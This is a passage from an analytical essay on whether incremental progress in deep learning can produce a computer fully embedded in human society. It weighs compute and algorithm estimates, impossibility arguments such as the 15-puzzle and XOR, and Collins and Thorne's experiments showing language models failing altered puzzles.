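If most progress has come from using more computing power, one could call that part incremental and the rest something else. Several groups have tried to measure how much progress came from computing power and how much from better algorithms. They usually measure an algorithm's improvement by how much computation it saves. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation to match the old one's performance, it is ten times as efficient.

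Ho and colleagues first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the difficulty of the test, so they could compare two models that had never taken the same test. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family the method stays the same and only the amount of computation changes, which shows how much computation is worth. Their equation is

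C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is the computation used in training, k is the return to more computation, and b is the quality of the method. They put k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. To gain as much from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. In other words, the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The uncertainty is very large, with estimates from 1 (no improvement at all) to 50. Total capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, so on the central figures better methods supplied slightly more than half of it.

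Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, arrived at a very different split. They analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to separate the effects of computation, release date and developer. The release date stands for algorithmic progress shared by all developers, which made computation 7.5 times as effective. Over the same period, the computation used for the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. They estimated that computation explained 77 per cent of the performance of the best early model and 88 per cent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late one.

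Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The top model in Mertens and colleagues' study, GPT-4.5, was not a reasoning model. It scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while o1, a reasoning model released earlier, scores 2.28. Mertens and colleagues therefore give good evidence about the era of pretraining, but little about what reinforcement learning added. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. This was some months before the first reasoning model, but every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The text rule therefore excludes much of the fastest progress on record.

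Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the network then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together they had reduced it by less than a factor of ten, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

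Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Before the transformer, many language systems used a design called the LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward. In small experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the amount of computation used in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The move to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text contributed another 3.7. Because gains multiply, their shares are measured by logarithms, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The figures rest on a long extrapolation from very small networks, which a writer for Epoch AI calls heroic, and they cover only the period before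 reasoning models.

If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, there is no single way to divide progress between the algorithm and scale. The transformer needed large computers to show its full value, and those computers would have achieved much less with an LSTM. The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, each with the same refinement. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of a plain transformer.

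Data is a third factor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and bodies of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that large models may depend less on carefully selected text, and that much of the work on methods served to make very large training runs possible. The result is still useful evidence about what the text rule allows, because a better selection of web pages is still a fixed body of human writing. Much of what other studies call algorithmic progress would therefore pass even the strictest of the rules.

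None of these divisions can settle what is incremental. An algorithmic change can leave the core alone, as the transformer did, and more computation can change how a model learns if it is used for reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining. That may be right as a measure of test performance, but it puts a new way of learning on the same scale as a better selection of web pages. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges a related weakness. Its measure of algorithmic progress does not distinguish achieving an existing ability with less computation from making a new ability possible, and the embedding claim is about a new ability.

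The estimates are still useful for forecasting. Mertens and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues both conclude that if most progress has come from computation, or if better algorithms help only at larger scales, progress should slow when companies can no longer afford to keep enlarging their training runs. A slowdown would make the embedding claim more plausible in practice, but it wouldn't show what a larger system could have done.

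### When a machine finds the new technique

Suppose an AI agent, built from a language model in the usual way, invents a method of training machines that uses neither neural networks nor gradient descent. Engineers use this method to build a machine, and it becomes fully embedded in human society. Under the core rule, the agent is in R(T0), but the new machine is not.

Suppose companies keep improving deep learning until one of their systems invents a different technique, and that technique produces an embedded computer. This would not refute Collins's claim that incremental progress will not produce one, if the claim is about techniques, because deep learning was not the right way to build it. If the claim is about what will happen when companies keep improving deep learning, it would be false. His wording allows either reading. He would have been right that a breakthrough was needed, though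 he presumably expected a person to make it.

The reading about techniques is better for testing his argument, which concerns what is wrong with the machines. The other reading suits the question of what the companies will end up with, but it has to require that the agent did the essential work of discovery. Otherwise, every method a researcher thought of while using a chatbot would count as a product of deep learning.

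AI companies already report that their systems do a lot of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the figures. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and a company survey estimated a productivity gain of roughly four times. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A survey of technical workers by METR, an independent research organisation, estimated a smaller gain of 1.4 to 2 times. All these figures measure the amount of work or the resources used, and lines of code are a poor measure of ideas, because an agent could write a lot of code for an ordinary transformer without getting any closer to a new technique.

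Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI could speed up its own development without more staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers: the return to research effort, which they put at 1; the rise in research productivity when AI models improve by one point on a capability index, about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared; and a measure of how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, about 6.5. The product is about 0.6, and it would have to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. If the other two numbers stayed fixed, the 9 per cent would have to rise to about 15. They call this calculation very rough and think the 9 per cent has been increasing.

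The embedding claim depends more on which kind of research AI speeds up than on the pace. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result cheaply, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new network designs, which are expensive to test. This could hold back overall progress. If training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only falls by half. On that account, AI researchers would mostly produce more of the steps that the core rule already permits, at least at first.

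In their model, AI can also improve very quickly at the narrow tasks that help with AI research without improving at broader ones, which are harder to check. Living in a society is one of the broader tasks. A program can test thousands of versions of a training algorithm overnight and keep the fastest, but it may take months among people to find out whether a machine has understood them.

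## What kind of impossibility is claimed, and what would support it?

The claim that incremental progress will not produce a fully embedded computer could mean any of five things, even after the starting date and the rule for incremental steps are settled. The table lists them from strongest to weakest. R(T0) is again the set of systems that engineers can build by permitted steps from the techniques of the starting date.

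| Strength | What it claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically or mathematically impossible | A fully embedded computer in R(T0) is a contradiction, like a largest prime number | A proof from exact definitions |
| Physically impossible | Such a computer would break a law of nature | A well-tested law and a derivation from it |
| Impossible with feasible resources | Such a computer could exist, but building it would take more data, computation, money or time than anyone will have | A minimum cost that no permitted method can beat, and a limit on what people can spend |
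| Forecast | Nobody will build one | Trends, the record of past attempts, and a reason to expect more of the same |
| Report | Nobody can see how to build one | Evidence of what well-informed people currently know |

If any of the first three claims is true, so is the forecast, but the forecast can be true even if all three are false. Nobody will ever run a daily passenger ferry from Cardiff to Antarctica, although no law of physics prevents it and a rich enough government could pay for it. Similarly, companies might never build a computer embedded in society because nobody wants to buy one. The report is a weaker claim still, because it can be true today and become false next week.

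Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem has no solution "as described in the claim", so a theorem rules out only what its claim describes. They conclude that many of the theorems they collected rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of security. Such a theorem would not affect the embedding claim, because an embedded machine does not have to be perfect. They also found that some theorems were too specific, or relied on unstated assumptions that limited their use. They list a proof that AI is uncontrollable, but mark it as not rigorous and as holding only under degenerate conditions.

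A mathematical proof of the embedding claim would have to be about training, since a network with a suitable reply to every conversation is possible in principle. It would also need a mathematical definition of embedding that both sides accepted. A physical law that supported the claim would have to allow embedding in brains, since people are physical systems and are embedded in societies, but forbid it in networks trained by gradient descent.

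The version about resources is more promising, but to show that embedding is out of reach, Collins would need to establish the minimum resources required by every method the rule permits. An estimate for one method would not be enough, because chess programs won with a method that needed fewer resources than the one Dreyfus had ruled out.

### What past failure supports

In 2021 Collins wrote that no machine could pass a suitably demanding Turing test. The lack of such a machine directly supported the report, since people would have known how to build one if one had existed. It also gave some support to the forecast, but it was not direct evidence for any of the three stronger claims, because the systems that had failed were a tiny part of R(T0).

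Even the support for the forecast depends on how similar the attempts are. If thirty attempts fail, and each had the same independent chance of success, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 10 per cent. Language models don't fit that assumption, because developers change each one to try to improve on the last. The failure of an early model is therefore poor evidence about a later one.

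In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines, or for squaring the circle, doubling the cube or trisecting an angle. It had no proof that any of these was impossible, but the long record of failed attempts was a good reason not to waste its members' time. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that ruler and compasses cannot double the cube or trisect every angle, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that they cannot square the circle. The case against perpetual motion became much stronger in the 1840s, when physicists worked out the conservation of energy.

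Failures can support a claim of impossibility indirectly, by supporting a theory that implies it. Each failed perpetual motion machine is weak evidence for the conservation of energy, which many unrelated measurements also support. The theory behind Collins's claim is his sociology of knowledge. If independent evidence showed that fluency comes only from socialisation, and that no permitted step can provide it, the failures of existing machines would be much stronger evidence of impossibility.

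### The 15-puzzle

The usual way to prove that a process of small steps cannot reach a target is to find an invariant, a property that the starting point has, that every permitted step preserves, and that the target lacks.

The 15-puzzle is a good example. Fifteen numbered tiles sit in a four-by-four frame with one empty space, and the player may slide a neighbouring tile into the space. The puzzle is solved when the tiles run from 1 to 15 in rows, with the space in the bottom right corner. According to Conrad's *The 15-Puzzle (and Rubik's Cube)*, the original challenge was to start with 14 and 15 swapped. The puzzle became a craze in the United States in 1880, and the puzzle-maker Sam Loyd later offered 1,000 dollars to anyone who could solve it from that position, which is impossible.

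We can see why by calling the empty space tile 16, reading the sixteen numbers row by row as a single list, and counting the pairs in which the larger number comes first. The solved position has no such pairs, and the swapped position has one, because 15 comes before 14.

Swapping two neighbours in the list changes this count by exactly one. Swapping two numbers with k others between them takes k + 1 swaps of neighbours to move the first number past the others and its partner, then k more to move the partner back. The total, 2k + 1, is always odd, so swapping any two numbers changes the count from even to odd or from odd to even. Every slide swaps tile 16 with another tile, so every slide does this.

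Cut the Knot's *Group Theory for Sam Loyd's Fifteen Puzzle* suggests colouring the frame like a chequerboard. Each slide moves the space to a square of the other colour. The space starts and finishes in the same corner, so the player must make an even number of slides. An even number of slides leaves an odd count odd. The swapped position has a count of one and the solved position has a count of zero, so no series of slides leads from one to the other.

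The invariant is the match between the count and the colour. Every slide switches the count between odd and even and also changes the colour, so if an odd count goes with the corner's colour at the start, it always will. MathWorld credits this result to Johnson (1879) and the converse, that the player can reach every arrangement the invariant allows, to Story (1879).

There are about 21 trillion arrangements, and a player can reach only half of them from any given start. Trying all the reachable ones at one per second would take more than 300,000 years, while the proof covers them all in a few lines.

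The player can't tell from his progress which half he is in. Starting from the swapped position, he can get fourteen of the fifteen tiles into their proper places, with the 11 in the bottom right corner and the space where the 11 belongs. He can never finish from the swapped position, even though a chart of tiles in place would suggest that he almost had.

The proof also depends on what counts as a move. Conrad mentions that the original puzzle had removable pieces, so a player could swap the 14 and the 15 by lifting them out. Johnson's theorem would still be true, because it is about sliding. Similarly, when people argue over whether a new way of training a network is incremental, they are arguing over whether the impossibility claim covers it.

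### A single threshold unit

The same kind of proof works for a very simple neural network, a threshold unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Training changes the weights and the threshold in small steps.

Suppose we want the unit to compute XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each of the four possible input pairs places a condition on the unit.

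| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The first condition requires t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t and therefore w₁ + w₂ > t. But the last condition requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

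The invariant is that, for any weights, the sums for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂, and so do the sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But XOR would require the first total to be at most 2t and the second to be greater than 2t.

A unit can still get three of the four cases right. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, it fails only when both inputs are 1. An engineer who watched its score rise from one case to three might expect it to reach four.

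Adding a hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output, removes the obstacle. For example, two hidden units can each receive both inputs with weights of 1. One has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The other has a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is XOR.

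### What readers made of *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built learning machines called perceptrons out of threshold units. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed their limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied machines in which fixed detectors, each connected to part of an image, fed one unit with adjustable weights. They proved that such a machine can determine whether an image has an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector is connected to the whole image. XOR is the same problem for an image made of two dots, each black or white.

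The theorem is still true, but it covered only machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units could compute any logical function, so the difficulty with more layers was how to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgement about this, that the extension to many layers would be "sterile". They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement.

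Many readers confused the theorem with the opinion and thought the book had shown that neural networks in general had no future. Collins writes that Minsky and others persuaded the AI community that neural networks were a dead end. Slow computers and the lack of a practical method for training hidden layers also contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised such a method, backpropagation, and demonstrated it on problems that included XOR.

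Suppose someone in 1969 had claimed that incremental progress on the perceptron would never produce one that computes XOR. The claim was provably true if incremental steps could change only the weights, but false if they could also add a layer. An invariant for deep learning would have to hold through every step the core rule permits, and that rule is much looser than either of these. Whether a lack of socialisation, or some mathematical limit on what computers can model, would hold through all those steps is a separate question.

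### Counterexamples

The embedding claim is that no member of R(T0) is fully embedded, which makes it a universal negative. Karl Popper pointed out an asymmetry in universal claims in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. One black swan refutes the claim that no swans are black, but however many white swans we find, there could still be a black one elsewhere.

Two old claims in number theory show how little a long run of failures can tell us. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat claimed that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube, and that the same is true of every higher power. In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a more general rule, which implied that no four fifth powers add up to a fifth power. By 1965 people had tried for generations to prove both claims and had found no counterexample to either. A year later, Leon Lander and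 Thomas Parkin reported the result of a computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can check that Euler was wrong. Fermat was right, as Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s.

The lack of an impossibility proof is therefore no evidence that incremental progress will produce a fully embedded computer. In 1965 nobody could prove Fermat's claim, but that did not make a counterexample more likely. A missing proof would be evidence if the proof should be easy to find and many people had looked for it. Neither is true of the embedding claim, because people have not agreed on the definition a proof would start from.

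Popper thought that refuting a theory took an effect others could reproduce, not just a single odd observation. A counterexample to the embedding claim needs confirmation both that the machine is fully embedded and that engineers reached it by permitted steps. A company might convince everybody that its machine is fully embedded but keep its training methods secret, which would leave open whether the steps were permitted.

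The optimists' claim has the opposite weakness. Hinton expected current techniques to solve the trophy problem eventually. A single success would prove him right, but he could answer any failure by asking for more time. Setting a date makes such a claim easier to test. In the BCS interview, Richards asked Collins about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029. If no machine has passed by the end of that year, Kurzweil will have been wrong, provided that everyone has agreed on which test he meant.

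### Who has to prove what?

Whoever makes a claim should support it, and a stronger claim needs stronger support. If Collins says that incremental progress cannot produce an embedded computer, he needs an invariant or a lower bound on the resources required. If Hinton says that it will, he needs evidence that the remaining problems are the kind that deep learning techniques can solve. Neither can establish his claim by pointing out that the other has not proved his.

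Collins and Thorne argue that those who see the growing abilities of language models as the dawn of general intelligence must explain why the models answered a puzzle differently from people. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant tries to choose the box containing a car and avoid those containing goats. In their version, the contestants had survived an apocalypse. Every model recommended the choice most likely to win the car, whereas all ten people whose answers they analysed considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

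That demand is fair for anyone who cites progress on familiar puzzles as evidence of general understanding. But the enthusiasts' lack of an explanation would not show that later models must fail. Collins and Thorne themselves expected models to solve the goat puzzle within a year or two, either by absorbing published discussion of it or because developers added the answer by hand. So although failure on this puzzle supports their case, only success on puzzles that nobody has discussed could count against it.

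In 2024 Collins made a different demand. Replying to a referee who thought that newer versions of ChatGPT had made his paper out of date, he asked what mechanism the developers had used to solve the problem. This makes sense if the purpose is to learn about human knowledge, which is Collins's interest. But it is too much to ask of a counterexample, since he allows a Level III machine to work in any way. The engineers would have to disclose enough about the machine's training to show that they had kept to the permitted steps, but they would not need to explain why it worked.

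Past mistakes don't settle who bears the burden of proof, because both critics and optimists have a poor record. Collins and Thorne say that critics had declared most of AI's startling breakthroughs impossible. They also joke about "von Neumann's Constant", according to which the next great breakthrough is always the same number of years away. Neither record is a fair sample, because people remember failed predictions better than unremarkable ones that came true.

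The burden of proof also depends on what is at stake. A hospital considering a machine for its reception desk can reasonably ask the seller to show that the machine understands patients, without first having to prove that it never will. Much of Collins's concern is practical in this way. He warns that a machine that usually works impressively is dangerous if it can still make an occasional devastating mistake, because its fluency makes people less likely to question it.

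### How strongly does Collins hold the claim?

In the version of the embedding claim that Conversational Leadership quotes, Collins says that no computer "will" become fully embedded through incremental progress, not that none can. Read literally, this is a very confident forecast with no end date. Baum took him to mean something stronger, that deep learning is "fundamentally incapable" of producing human-level intelligence.

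Collins was less confident when he spoke to Richards. He first said that AI would not get to Level III, then added, "It won't even get to level 3 by the current means, I don't think." The final "I don't think" turns a flat prediction into an opinion. About Kurzweil's date, he said only that he did not agree that anyone could foresee a way for a machine to pass a good enough test by then.

He also gave Richards an argument that sounds like a case for impossibility. People do not know how they are so sensitive to context, he said, so how could they know how to build that sensitivity into a machine? This is a serious objection to programs written rule by rule, but a network can learn to do things that nobody knows how to write down.

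In 2021 Collins said that if machines reached Level III, he would be ready to say that human intelligence "has been simulated artificially". The machines would have to be fluent in the hardest tests of context, and their makers could not simply use tricks to convince an audience. He noted that some people who understood what such a test involved expected machines to pass it fairly soon, perhaps in his lifetime.

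These terms show that he does not regard a Level III machine as logically or physically impossible, but not how he would react to one that engineers reached by small steps, because he would be just as delighted with one that came from a breakthrough. His remark in the same article that a huge increase in capacity might or might not be enough is more relevant, because he would not have left that open if he thought he had found an invariant.

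Collins's 2024 explanation of why he makes such claims may account for some of the changes in tone. He compared outside critics to a "red team", whose job is to look for weaknesses in the other side's work. He wrote that it is useful for critics to argue that developers will "never" manage one thing without doing another, and that if the critics turn out to be wrong, everyone will have learned something. On this account, "never" is partly a challenge. That is a sensible way to run a debate, but the usefulness of the challenge is not evidence that the embedding claim is true.

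Collins and Thorne are even more cautious in one passage of their 2026 paper. They say that unforeseeable developments could overturn their arguments, because "we are analysts not prophets". Yet they later state flatly that the technology of large language models "is not going to exceed human understanding". Their reason is that new questions will always arise that nobody has written about, and the models will fail on them.

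That would be an invariant if it held for every permitted step, but Collins and Thorne give a reason to doubt this. They think models that handle speech could mimic human socialisation, and they imagine placing one among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation. They expect that it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacked. But the core rule permits training on speech and does not forbid the apprenticeship. Their unqualified statement therefore applies to models that learn mainly from writing. For deep learning as a whole, Collins has made a forecast, which he has sometimes hedged, and explained why he expects it to come true.

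## Does the argument from socialisation support the claim?

Collins expects incremental progress to fail because of what he thinks human knowledge is and how people acquire it. His argument has four steps.

1. Human knowledge is collective. It belongs to groups, and individuals draw it from the groups they live in.
2. Much of it is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. People acquire it by taking part in groups, mostly by talking, and in a certain order.
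3. Language models learn from what people have written.
4. Language models therefore lack something that the members of a society have.

Collins thinks the order of learning matters because the earliest stage lays the foundations of moral understanding. In 2024 he described children learning speech and moral ideas at home, then reading and writing at school, and sometimes a specialist language at university or in an apprenticeship. A language model starts with writing, so it misses what happens at home. A parent who always calls the same object a rattle teaches the child that the world contains stable things and that some statements about them are true. A child whose parent called it a rattle one day and a dog the next might never learn to name anything. Collins thinks the internet offers every possible opinion and lacks this stability.

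Collins calls part of this speculation, and one of his own observations counts against it. He says that language models write brilliant English because nearly everyone whose text they are trained on is a fluent writer. But he thinks a native language is one of the two main things children learn at home, so a machine can apparently learn one of them from text. He replies that writers on the internet agree about English far more than they agree about anything else. He may be right, but then the obstacle is how well organised the text is, which developers can change.

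### Which step could supply an invariant?

The embedding claim also requires that no permitted change to the technique can supply what the models lack, so one of the four steps would have to contain an invariant.

The collective nature of knowledge can't be the invariant, because it is a fact about people and would still be true if a machine joined a society. The way people acquire tacit knowledge is also a fact about people. Baum points out that Collins argues here by analogy with his own profession. A sociologist who lives among the people he studies comes to make everyday judgements much as they do, and perhaps a machine could do the same. But the analogy shows only that participation works for a person, not that nothing else would work for a machine, which is what the embedding claim requires.

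The argument's only step about the machines is that they learn only from writing. Under the text rule, every permitted change preserves this property, because the rule allows learning only from a fixed body of human writing. The argument also depends on the premise that no machine with this property could be embedded. If embedding means having a history of taking part in society, the premise is true by definition, and the argument succeeds but we learn little from it. If embedding means performing as members of society do, only experiments can settle whether the premise is true. Under the core rule, learning only from writing isn't an invariant, because engineers may also train the network on speech or on its own dealings with people.

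The delay that Collins and Thorne describe is a better candidate. If new understandings always begin in conversation, a machine that learns from writing will always learn them late.

### From talk to text

According to Collins and Thorne, a new scientific idea starts in conversation among a small group. The members argue about it and reach some agreement, and part of what they have learned gets into papers and eventually textbooks. A language model has nothing to draw on at the start, gives haphazard answers while the written discussion is unsettled, and gives sound ones once the writers agree. Collins and Thorne attribute this improvement to changes in the text, though an observer who keeps asking about the same topic concludes that the models have become cleverer.

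Their example of the early stage is the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works with high-voltage pulses. Many scientists tried to build one from circuit diagrams. Because the capacitor was heavy, they put it on the bench, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the lead between the capacitor and the electrode short. A longer lead has more inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current more strongly. Builders could pass on the short lead without knowing this, and they only later described the difference in terms of inductance.

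The case shows that written instructions can omit something vital, and that people can pick it up from one another without understanding it. But Collins and Thorne add that the person who invented the upside-down mounting was probably thinking about inductance. If so, someone who knew the published physics could have worked out that the lead should be short without visiting anybody, even though the writing about TEA lasers left this out.

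Their other main example concerns a judgement that is harder to write down. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard type of detector, which sends light through a vacuum. The paper's author was a physics professor, and one respondent thought it "professionally done", but the group recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. They explained that they had not heard of the author or the journal, that the author had achieved little, and that the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. They also mentioned tacit aspects of style and said that attacks on relativity were out of date. Collins added that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

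Collins and Thorne say that physicists acquire these criteria almost entirely by talking to other physicists. That may be true, but a model with a search tool could check several of the criteria in written sources, such as whether anyone cites the journal, what else the author has published and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in this way. They object that statistics would rule out every radical idea from the outset, whereas physicists know that they might be missing an unknown Einstein. But the physicists knew of that risk and still dismissed the paper. The evidence so far covers only physicists, but researchers could easily give a panel of models the same paper, mixed with mainstream papers and a few unorthodox ones that later proved right, and ask which a specialist would follow up.

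Some of the models' judgements on settled questions are already good. Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no, although many people claim online that they do. Collins and Thorne suggest either that the written evidence now points clearly one way or that developers have overridden it. They planned to keep asking, in case political pressure on American health research changed the literature and, with it, the models' answers. Repeating the question is a good test of their mechanism, but it would be better if they could tell the two explanations apart.

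### The goat and the car

The experiment that Collins and Thorne rely on most began with a joke version of the Monty Hall problem. In the ordinary problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, A, to try to win a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to B. The contestant should switch, because A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves a two-in-three chance for B. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors. It still worked through the probabilities and recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen where the car was.

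About a year later, ChatGPT could answer the glass-door question correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that it had learned from online discussion of Fraser's question or that somebody had added the answer by hand. They devised the apocalypse question to see how models would answer a version nobody had discussed. The 20 models advised the contestant to switch, and seven of them mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might affect what she wanted.

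Collins and Thorne explained the ordinary problem and its solution to a group of people, then asked them about the apocalypse version. Fourteen replied. Collins and Thorne excluded two who gave no reasons and two who argued with the standard solution. The other ten all considered the value of the goat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a two-in-three chance of hiding one. One person chose C, where the goat was already in view. Two wrongly thought that A and B were equally likely to hide a goat. The people were therefore better than the models at seeing what the question was about, though some were worse at the probabilities.

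The gap between people and models is large enough that the small numbers are not the main problem. Even if all four excluded people had ignored the goat's value, ten people out of 14 would have considered it, compared with none of the 20 models. If people and models had been equally likely to consider it, a split this extreme would happen by chance about once in 131,000 trials. But this calculation treats the models as independent, which they were not. Six came from OpenAI and four from Google, and all of them had probably learned from much the same text. The exclusions matter more to the claim that the people were unanimous, because someone who replied only "yes" may have reasoned exactly as the models did.

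The instructions also favoured the people, who heard the ordinary problem first and so would wonder why the second version included an apocalypse. The models received only the altered version. The question also didn't specify what the contestant hoped to win, which in a Monty Hall game is normally the car, so advising a switch was not exactly a mistake, though a good answer would have mentioned the goat. A single question can't show whether the models were poor at using social context or merely missed it once. A fairer experiment would give both groups the same introduction and ask each model dozens of different questions, many times each.

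The models also date from April 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models in a published study. The closest study is *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), which tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. In its disguised version of Monty Hall, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep whose billionaire owner will pay a lot for its return. The contestant wants the billionaire's sheep. The host can't tell the two sheep apart and opens one of the other doors, revealing the ordinary one.

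The contestant should not change her choice, although several models answered that she should. If she has chosen the billionaire's sheep, the host has to show the ordinary one. If she has chosen the car, he shows the ordinary sheep only half the time, and if she has chosen the ordinary sheep, he can't show it at all. He is therefore twice as likely to show the ordinary sheep if she has the billionaire's sheep as if she has the car, so staying gives her a two-in-three chance of getting the billionaire's sheep.

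This confirms that models in 2026 could still give the familiar answer to an altered question. But it doesn't confirm Collins and Thorne's explanation. The contestant's preference for the sheep is explicit in the question, so a model needs no knowledge of society to recognise it. Many people would also get the question wrong.

### Too little text or too much?

Collins and Thorne call this kind of mistake overshadowing. It happens when people have written so much about a familiar problem that a model gives the usual answer even after someone changes the question. They take two examples from Nikhil Anand. In the usual story of Schrödinger's cat, a live cat goes into a box with a radioactive substance that may or may not trigger its death. Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was dead when it went in and asked for the probability that it was alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent. He also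 asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, in a boat that could carry them both. GPT-4o had the farmer take the goat across and then go back, as he must in the usual puzzle, where he also has to move a wolf and a cabbage.

Overshadowing makes Collins and Thorne's theory harder to test, because a model's failure can now be explained either by too little writing about a question or by too much about a similar one. They admit that the failure on the apocalypse question could be described in either way. If the cause was too little text about goats after an apocalypse, more text should fix it, whereas if it was too much text about Monty Hall, a model might do better by checking its first answer against the question. The theory can predict something only if its supporters say beforehand which kind of failure they expect.

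People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. So overshadowing doesn't distinguish a machine from a member of society unless machines are much more prone to it.

Avena and colleagues found that language models' accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average when they disguised well-known paradoxes, though they warn that some of the stronger models recognised the paradoxes anyway. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on questions that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. The models averaged 84.9 per cent on the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent on the imitations, which they often got wrong by looking for a clever answer. Models that could recite more of the genuine riddles also solved more of them, which suggests they relied on memory, but a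 more capable model might be better at both remembering and reasoning.

### The car wash

The apocalypse question depends on a guess about what survivors want. A better example of knowledge that people rarely write down is that washing a car at a car wash requires taking the car there. In early 2026 several researchers told models that the car wash was 50 or 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples in which Gemini and DeepSeek both recommend walking, on the grounds that driving such a short distance is inefficient.

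*The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance and measured how strongly seven models preferred one answer to the other. As a control, it used a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. For a car wash, the distance should make no difference. But in all seven models, the preference changed with distance along much the same curve for both trips, with the car wash curve shifted towards driving. The models apparently gave some weight to the need for the car, but did not treat it as a requirement. Across this and two other scenarios of the same kind, six of the models got only 9 out of 108 questions right. The method made the models answer without working anything out first.

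These results pose a problem for the view that text gives a model most of what it needs. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) calls language models microcosms of society and argues that they have already absorbed its morality. It makes an exception for small communities that leave little writing, which is close to Collins's point about small groups. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that by imitating human reasoning, models also pick up people's values and their sense of what is relevant. Its example is that a model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material. But a model can have a good sense of what is monstrous and still make an everyday mistake, such as recommending walking to the car wash to get a car washed.

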